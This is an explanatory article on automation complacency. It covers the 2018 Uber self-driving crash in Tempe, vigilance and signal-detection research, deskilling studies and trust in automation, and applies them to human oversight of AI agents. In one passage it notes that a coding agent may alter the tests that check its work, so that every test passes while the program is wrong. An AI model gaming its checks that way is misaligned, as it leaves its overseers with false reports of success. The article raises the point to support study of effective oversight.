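# Automation complacency: how people stop checking systems that seem reliable, and whether human-like AI makes it worse

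## What supervising an automated system involves

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants, because the system seems reliable. It can arise wherever a person supervises a machine. Pilots and plant operators have faced the problem for decades, and people who hand work to artificial intelligence now face it too.

An accident in 2018 shows how automation complacency comes about. On the evening of March 18, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental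 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events in fractions of a second.

A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. That night she was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the center console, and she looked down toward that spot for 34 percent of the time the car was moving.

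Uber's automated system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the category, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case the hazard was false and to let the operator take control if it was real. The first audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

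The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency." They also faulted Uber, which had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one about five months earlier, rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars, and had no effective measures against complacency. Watching television at work can be both misconduct and an effect of complacency. Uber's rules forbade phone use, but its infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators breaking that rule in less than a year. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In an ordinary car that would very likely have ended in a crash, but the automated system drove well enough to avoid one.

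### Hits, misses and silent failures

Supervision has the same basic structure in a car, a power station or an office. A system acts, and a supervisor is responsible for watching it and stepping in when it fails. Failures are rare, and the supervisor has some chance to intervene. Reliability is the share of cases in which the system does the right thing. Supervisors seldom know that figure, so they use their own estimate, the perceived reliability, which comes largely from how the system has behaved so far. Seventy-three completed loops are a good deal of evidence that a car can handle a route, but much less evidence of how it will respond to something its designers left out, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, for which Uber's software made no provision.

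*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor has to pick out cues that something is going wrong from everything else. Noticing a failure is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and stepping in when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of failures that the supervisor notices, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled cases in which the supervisor steps in.

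When failures are rare, a supervisor can raise many more false alarms than hits. A system that is 99 percent reliable fails in about 10 of every 1,000 cases. A supervisor with a hit rate of 80 percent catches 8 of those failures and misses 2. If the same supervisor also steps in needlessly in 5 percent of the 990 sound cases, that adds about 50 false alarms, roughly six for every hit. Demanding stronger evidence before stepping in would reduce the false alarms but let more failures through. Even if the supervisor never checked, 990 of the 1,000 cases would turn out fine, so a long run without trouble is little evidence that anyone is watching.

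The same terms apply to machines that detect things, and the two errors can again differ widely in their consequences. If software that scans the track ahead of a driverless train mistakes an object for a person, the needless braking might only cause a delay, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Missing a real person can be fatal. Uber's one-second hold on braking reduced the harm from the machine's false alarms by relying on the operator to detect real hazards.

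A supervisor's chance of catching a failure also depends on whether the system signals it. A silent failure gives no outward sign, so a supervisor finds it only by looking for it. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the driving system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she had taken manual control. But the system reported no fault at any point in the trip, and until a fifth of a second before impact, the only evidence of trouble was on the road ahead.

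### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why this job is hard is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She began with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and wants to eliminate the operator. Designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator has to do the rest. In practice, that means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they go wrong.

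Taking over requires practice, which automation removes. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand makes few moves and brings the process smoothly to its new level, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who was once experienced but has since only monitored may be a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry lacks that feel and must act on very little information. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual is wrong and the work calls for more skill than normal.

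Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until it is too late to recover the process. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously."

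A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, then asks a person to confirm that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this task impossible. The person cannot follow the decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was too weak to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be strong enough to approve them. Her claim seems too strong as a general rule, since checking an answer can be far easier than producing one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to cases in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems, though it describes the research as a whole as mixed.

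To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Neither is a complete solution, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems therefore present what she called perhaps the final irony, because they rarely need manual intervention but may need the greatest investment in operator training.

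The Tempe crash supports only part of this argument. The operator could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. Doing so required no more than ordinary driving skill, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Discussions of automation often conflate several different problems, including failing to look and being unable to act. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research in aviation, quotes a 1997 list by Kaber and Endsley that distinguishes the vigilance decrement, complacency, the decay of manual skill, and a loss of awareness of what the system is doing. The list omits automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence.

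| In plain words | Term | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiring of watching | Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals falls as time on watch goes on | A guard overlooks an intruder late in a quiet shift |
| Choosing to check less | Complacency | The supervisor looks less than the risk warrants, because the system seems reliable | A test driver watches a show while the car drives |
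| Deferring to advice | Automation bias | The machine's answer stands in for the person's own weighing of evidence | A doctor accepts a computer's reading that the scan contradicts |
| Losing skill | Deskilling | The person does the task less well without the machine | A pilot flies clumsily after years on autopilot |

One accident can involve several of these, but the details often make one more likely than the others. Tiredness seems less likely in the Tempe crash because the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and the operator's longest look away came only about fifteen minutes into the drive on public roads.

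### Measuring the loss of skill

Deskilling has been easier to predict than to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed four Polish centers that began in late 2021 to use software that marks possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

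Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

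This is a large drop in a short time, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the start of 2022, the centers filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

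A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of examinations before they had the software and 30.0 percent afterward. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3 and 27.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial could have missed a modest decline because it included few doctors and didn't count smaller polyps.

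The Polish study found that doctors' unaided performance fell while they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop. The Polish team attributed the fall to doctors becoming less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without help they are used to. That sounds more like reduced effort than lost ability, and so closer to complacency than the word "deskilling" implies.

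AI agents may have a similar effect. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend the work without the agent, most of the early advantage disappeared. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lost a skill they once had, these programmers seem never to have gained the knowledge.

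### People as the check on AI

Developers and lawmakers nevertheless count on people to catch what AI systems get wrong. According to research by Huang and colleagues, which *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites, experienced programmers control coding agents by prompting them, approving their plans and validating their results. Legislation commonly calls for effective human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a version of Bainbridge's irony in which companies build many AI systems to improve on fallible human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee them, as often happens in medical diagnosis.

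*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to agents. As a system grows more capable, people find it harder to intervene reliably, and they are least prepared for the rare events in which their intervention matters most. Agents can also make failures harder to see. In Tempe, anyone who looked up could have seen the pedestrian. A coding agent, by contrast, fills in whatever its instructions left vague and may alter the tests that check its work. A supervisor can then see every test pass even though the program is wrong, and will find the fault only by reading what the agent changed.

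## Why watching for rare events gets worse with time

The half-hour limit in Bainbridge's argument goes back to the Second World War. British airmen searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. They missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His 1948 paper began the experimental study of this decline, called the vigilance decrement.

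### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a 6-inch pointer that moved around a blank white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

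Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely. Mackworth asked another group to listen for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came, after an hour, and they were urged to try harder. A further group watched a second display, on which an aircraft was supposedly about to enter a danger zone. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals there, but the warning made no difference.

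Other laboratories soon found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reproduces three early curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. People detected roughly 67 to 85 percent of the signals at the start and between 50 and 75 percent after 80 minutes or more. In many later studies, at least half of the loss occurred within 15 minutes. The smooth curves are averages, and individual people rarely follow them closely (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

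### Two ways to miss a signal

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might miss more signals. It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence of a signal, such as how far the pointer seemed to jump. Signals produce more evidence on average than ordinary events, but the amount varies enough that the two ranges overlap, so the observer needs a cut-off above which to report a signal.

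Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero the observer cannot tell signals from anything else, and at 2 the overlap is moderate. The response criterion is the cut-off. Hits can fall because sensitivity drops and the observer gets worse at distinguishing signals, or because the criterion rises and the observer, who sees as well as before, wants stronger evidence before reporting one. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as hits, so researchers need both rates to tell which has changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object that the field has mostly relied on hits alone.

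The criterion matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose that a share p of cases is bad and the supervisor wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible. The best policy is to step in whenever the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad case as from a sound one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If both kinds of case follow bell curves of the same width, and evidence is counted in standard deviations above the average sound case, the cut-off c and the hit rate are

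c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−c). With d′ = 2 throughout, the formulas give these results.

| Share of bad cases | Cost of a miss | β | Cut-off c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Same as a false alarm | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | Same as a false alarm | 99 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
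| 1 in 100 | 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal supervisor's hit rate drops from 84 to 10 percent when bad cases go from one in two to one in 100, even though the supervisor's eyesight and skill stay the same. In 10,000 cases, 100 of them bad, this supervisor misses 90 and raises about 5 false alarms. That is about 95 errors, compared with 100 for someone who never looked. Keeping the old cut-off would catch 84 of the bad cases but would also raise about 1,570 false alarms.

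Misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel, β returns to 1 and the best hit rate is 84 percent again. The supervisor must then accept about 19 false alarms for every failure caught.

### Rare targets in visual search

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30 percent when one bag in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the skipped steps in Mackworth's experiment, which were gone in a second, each bag stayed on the screen until the searcher decided.

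Part of the effect comes from the shift in criterion given by the formula. When targets are rare, searchers raise fewer false alarms and find a smaller share of the targets. But they also search each image less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image and decided faster that nothing was there. Some targets are therefore missed because the searcher never looked at them, and being more willing to report doubtful objects would not have helped.

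The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including having two people search together, forcing searchers to slow down, and mixing in other targets that appeared often. The only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had loosened searchers' criterion for reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases with a known target did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

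In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, but frequency had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. So telling supervisors that a miss would be terrible may not be enough to make them search as if failures were common.

Trained professionals are susceptible too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies of radiologists and airport screeners, and studies in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no such effect even in novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

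### What changes during a watch

Mackworth's signals were as rare in the first half hour as in the last, so rarity alone does not explain why detection falls with time. Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers become less sensitive to signals or stricter about what they report as one. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured a fall in sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers may instead stop attending to the display for a while, during which they would report neither real signals nor imagined ones.

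For a time, the kind of task seemed to determine whether sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1979 experiment in which Parasuraman had people listen for rare target sounds over 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and listeners had to compare each one's loudness with a remembered standard. However, when See and colleagues pooled 42 studies in 1995, they found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

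Some of those losses may be artifacts. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm. If the criterion then becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, so the usual calculation shows a loss of sensitivity. They tested this by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, which were animals without four legs and so easier to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

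McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, separated the possibilities more directly. They asked 356 people to watch pairs of small marks on a noisy screen, at 40 pairs a minute, and report any pair whose marks were unusually far apart. Because the separation varied, the researchers could plot how often people responded at each distance. A stricter criterion shifts that curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity flattens it, and lapses lower its top because inattentive people miss even obvious cases. The curves showed that people adopted stricter criteria and lapsed more over time. They also gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, although the team had made the task demanding to provoke one. The team then reanalyzed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

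Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. By contrast, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, measured a fall in sensitivity (d′) over 18 minutes, which was smaller when people received feedback on their performance. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out losses of sensitivity in every kind of task. Still, the recent evidence points mainly to stricter criteria and lapses, so the decrement looks less like failing perception than researchers once supposed.

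### Exhaustion, boredom and better things to do

Researchers also disagree about why people lapse or become stricter. The oldest of the leading explanations is that close watching exhausts a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made performance worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) adds an experiment in which accuracy fell faster when people also had to hold locations in memory.

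Mackworth's telephone message is hard to explain on this view, because it improved detection without giving anyone a rest. One reply is that people keep a reserve for short efforts. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that glycogen, a store of sugar in the brain's support cells, is this reserve, but they say the proposal needs more evidence. McCarley and colleagues also count their results against exhaustion, because an exhausted observer should be worse at telling signals apart. That doesn't quite follow, since exhaustion might instead cause more frequent lapses.

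Another explanation is that watching is too dull to hold people's attention. In some experiments, people did better on an undemanding task when they also had a second task, and making the work more varied improved performance. Schwartzman and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, interrupted students during a short online task to ask what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered more as the task went on, and accuracy tended to fall more among those whose wandering increased most. This doesn't establish which came first, because people who notice they are doing badly may stop trying. Boredom also doesn't easily explain why accuracy can decline more steeply on harder tasks. One study found a decline at low and high mental load but not in between, which would allow both boredom and exhaustion to be causes, but other studies have not always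 reproduced this result.

A third group of theories treats attention as something people allocate. On the opportunity-cost account, a watcher continually compares the value of staying on the task with the value of thinking about something else, mostly without being aware of it. After an hour of watching an empty radar screen, almost anything else seems more attractive. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. Rewards also help, though in one experiment only briefly. The account's weakness is that nobody can observe the comparison, so it can be made to fit many results after the fact. It also has to explain why Mackworth's danger-zone warning had no effect, even though it should have made the task seem more important.

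Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the total amount of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes. In their model, the mind wanders by default and staying on task takes effort. The model fits much of the evidence, but Hemmerich and colleagues find its explanation of why control weakens rather abstract.

A simpler explanation doesn't depend on fatigue or boredom. After analyzing 30 published studies, Craig suggested in 1978 that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and gradually adjust their responses to the true rate. They would then be learning the value of p in the formula above and raising their criterion to match. This fits the finding that people who practice with frequent signals detect more in later sessions, whatever the rate is by then. But it explains a stricter criterion better than it explains lapses. Lupiáñez and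 colleagues conclude that no single theory covers everything, and that will probably remain true because a watch can produce both a stricter criterion and lapses.

### Outside the laboratory

Critics have asked whether the decrement is partly a product of the experiments, because missing a pointer's skip harms nobody and the participants did not choose to watch it. The largest test in real work comes from breast screening in England. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analyzed how 360 specialists read the X-rays of 1,069,566 women, about 1 percent of whom had cancer. The specialists worked at their own pace and took breaks when they liked.

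Specialists reading breast-screening images did not get measurably worse at detecting cancer over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. But they called back fewer women for further tests, from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists called back so many women at first that a higher threshold excluded mainly those with minimal signs of disease. The order of the cases doesn't seem to explain the result. Two specialists read each woman's images, and in half of the trial they went through the batch in opposite directions, yet both became faster and called back fewer women.

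An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found the same shift. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19 percent, while detected cancers fell by only 5 percent. A stricter criterion can therefore do almost no harm, but that depends on how strict the reader was at the start.

A car or a chemical plant keeps running while someone supervises it, unlike a mammogram or a coding agent's request for approval, which waits until someone responds. The supervisor may see no failure for weeks. Molloy and Parasuraman studied a similar situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants watched for half an hour, and only one failure occurred, either early or late in the session. The researchers also varied the complexity of the work, from a simple display to a flight simulation in which participants had other tasks to perform while automation controlled the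 engine.

Each person in the experiment had only one failure to find, and people were more likely to notice it when it came early than when it came late. Detection can therefore get worse with time even when there is only one signal. People did worst when they had other tasks. With a single failure per person, the experiment could not show whether the late group had stopped looking or had looked and dismissed what they saw. The effect of the extra tasks suggests that not looking was at least part of the problem, because a busy person has to decide how often to check the engine gauges and has little reason to check again if they have been steady all session.

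## Complacency, or checking less because a system seems reliable

Checking a steady gauge less often is complacency only if the risk warrants more checking. Researchers took some time to find a way to measure this.

### From an attitude to a behavior

The term comes from aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of flight incidents, and its analysts could code an incident as involving "complacency". Their 1976 manual defined this as "self-satisfaction" that may make people less vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that all is well with the system. But analysts can't observe self-satisfaction in an incident report. They infer it from the fact that a crew missed something, so it can't also explain why the crew missed it. In 1992, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues still called the term poorly defined in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

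In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey divided complacency into three observable parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a failure or reacts to it late.

The second part of the definition is the hardest to apply, because someone has to set the standard for how much checking is enough. Most experimenters have instead compared two groups and called the one that caught fewer failures complacent, although people who check less may be checking as much as the risk warrants. The third part, which requires that checking less has a consequence, is easier to apply in the laboratory than on the road. On a strict reading, the Uber operator's longest look away from the road in Tempe was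 not complacency because it had no consequence, even though the same behavior later led to the crash.

### Trust and what people do with it

Trusting a machine too much is different from failing to check it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. They treated reliance as a behavior. Beliefs about a machine affect how much a person trusts it, and trust affects what the person intends to do, but whether they do it also depends on circumstances. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Circumstances can also keep a nurse from checking a monitor that they have doubts about, if another patient needs attention. So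 a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of where someone looked.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and it leads people to rely on automation where they shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew stepping in, then ran aground. People can also trust a system less than its abilities warrant, which is called distrust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

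Lee and See distinguish more than too much trust from too little. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. It is poor if a system gets much worse and its supervisor's trust hardly changes. A supervisor with high functional specificity trusts some parts or modes of a system more than others, and one with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as conditions change. These distinctions fit the Tempe crash better than plain overtrust does. A test driver could reasonably trust the car to follow a familiar route, but a driver with a single overall level of trust would also have relied on it to deal with the pedestrian.

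People may trust a system because of its record, because they understand how it works, or because they know what its designers built it to do. Supervisors often have little to go on except the record. Lee and See argue that trust based on the record alone is more fragile than trust based on several of these reasons.

### The 1993 experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experiments to show that people monitor automation badly under conditions that should make them complacent. The 1992 report describes one of these experiments in detail. Twenty-four people did three jobs at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure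 gauges. The computer did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position. When the computer detected the fault, it lit a red warning light and corrected the problem within four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, wrongly indicating that everything was fine, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the displaced pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual jobs, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

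Some participants had steady automation. For half of them, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 percent), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25 percent). For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. If so, even mediocre automation should make people complacent as long as its performance stays constant.

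In the first ten minutes, the difference in how many of the computer's misses people caught with steady and varying automation was too small to be reliable. In all eleven later blocks, people with varying automation caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady automation stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the effect began at about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers shut off the automation, leaving all 16 faults in each block to the person. People from the steady group then improved, but they never caught up with the varying group.

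Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. Both groups had been good at the gauge task when they practiced it by hand. They also responded equally fast. The group with varying automation did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so its better detection did not come from neglecting those tasks. This suggests that the other group could have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at tracking or fuel management.

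In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught the faults the computer missed very efficiently, whether its reliability was steady or varied. So the faults were easy enough to see, and having something else to do reduced detection. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, got worse even though they had nothing to do except watch.

One result doesn't fit the usual claim that people stop checking because a system seems reliable. Among people with steady automation, those whose computer missed 7 of 16 faults did no better or worse than those whose computer missed 2. A computer that missed almost half the faults can hardly have seemed reliable. Perhaps its steadiness was enough to make people check less, as Langer's idea implies. But the experiment had only 24 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In another 1993 study, May and colleagues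 found that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though they still did worse than people who monitored by hand.

Attitudes also didn't predict behavior in the expected way. Lee and See describe a related experiment in which people first completed a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency. With steady automation, high scorers caught 53.4 percent of the failures and low scorers only 18.7 percent, the opposite of what the questionnaire's designers would have predicted. Lee and See suggest, by analogy with findings about trust between people, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. This explanation is only a suggestion, but the result is a reason to be wary of treating complacency as a trait of certain people.

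The cost of poor checking depends on how much the automation is catching at the time. If r is the automation's reliability and h is the supervisor's hit rate for the faults it misses, then

share of faults caught = r + (1 − r) × h

In the first 1993 experiment, r averaged about 0.72 under both steady and varying automation. A supervisor with a hit rate of 0.80 brings the total to 0.94. One with a hit rate of 0.35, roughly midway between the two figures from the questionnaire study, brings it to 0.82. If r were 0.99, the totals would be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.994. When the automation breaks down completely, r falls to zero and the totals are 0.80 and 0.35. Poor checking is therefore hard to notice while the automation works, but after a complete breakdown the total depends entirely on the supervisor. The formula assumes that the hit rate stays the same after the breakdown, which is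 too pessimistic, since the people in the experiment started to catch more.

### When failures are very rare

Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to matter with automation that was at least 99 percent reliable, but their experiment could not show this. The monitor they used missed two faults every ten minutes, which is more than anyone would accept in a real system, and those failures gave participants plenty of reminders to check it.

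*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies with a setup closer to real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they monitored automated systems. The studies examined how monitoring was affected by the automation's reliability, the complexity of what people had to monitor, their experience with the system and their trust in it. People who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less effectively. That fits common sense. It seems at odds with the questionnaire result, but trust in a particular system is different from a general disposition to trust. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, concluded that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states in a highly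 reliable system. If so, the supervisors who know a system best could be the most likely to miss its first failure.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising automation that handled three search feeds and made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 percent identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm. A false alarm puts something on the screen to examine, but the miss produced no alert.

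These figures show that people missed errors but not where they were looking, which eye-tracking can help establish. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting paths, then had it overlook one conflict. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than when they worked without the aid. There is less evidence on whether trust makes people look less. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes findings as scarce, although earlier experiments by the same team suggested that people who trusted the automation more looked at it less.

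People often miss an automated system's first failure but tend to do better with later ones, because they have learned that the system can fail. In laboratory studies, experimenters usually present several failures in one session and average the results. In a plant or an aircraft, the first failure may be the only one, so these averages probably overstate how well people would handle it.

### An attentional account

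In the model from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, complacency starts with a tendency to rely on automation without checking it, which they call complacency potential. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes and past experience, as well as how reliable and consistent the automation is and how much of the work it does.

A tendency toward complacency leads to a miss only when other work competes for attention, as tracking and fuel management did in the 1993 study. The supervisor then gives the automated task less attention than it needs. They may look at it less often, or they may look without taking anything in, so eye-tracking can't always show whether they were paying attention. Either way, their picture of what the system is doing goes out of date.

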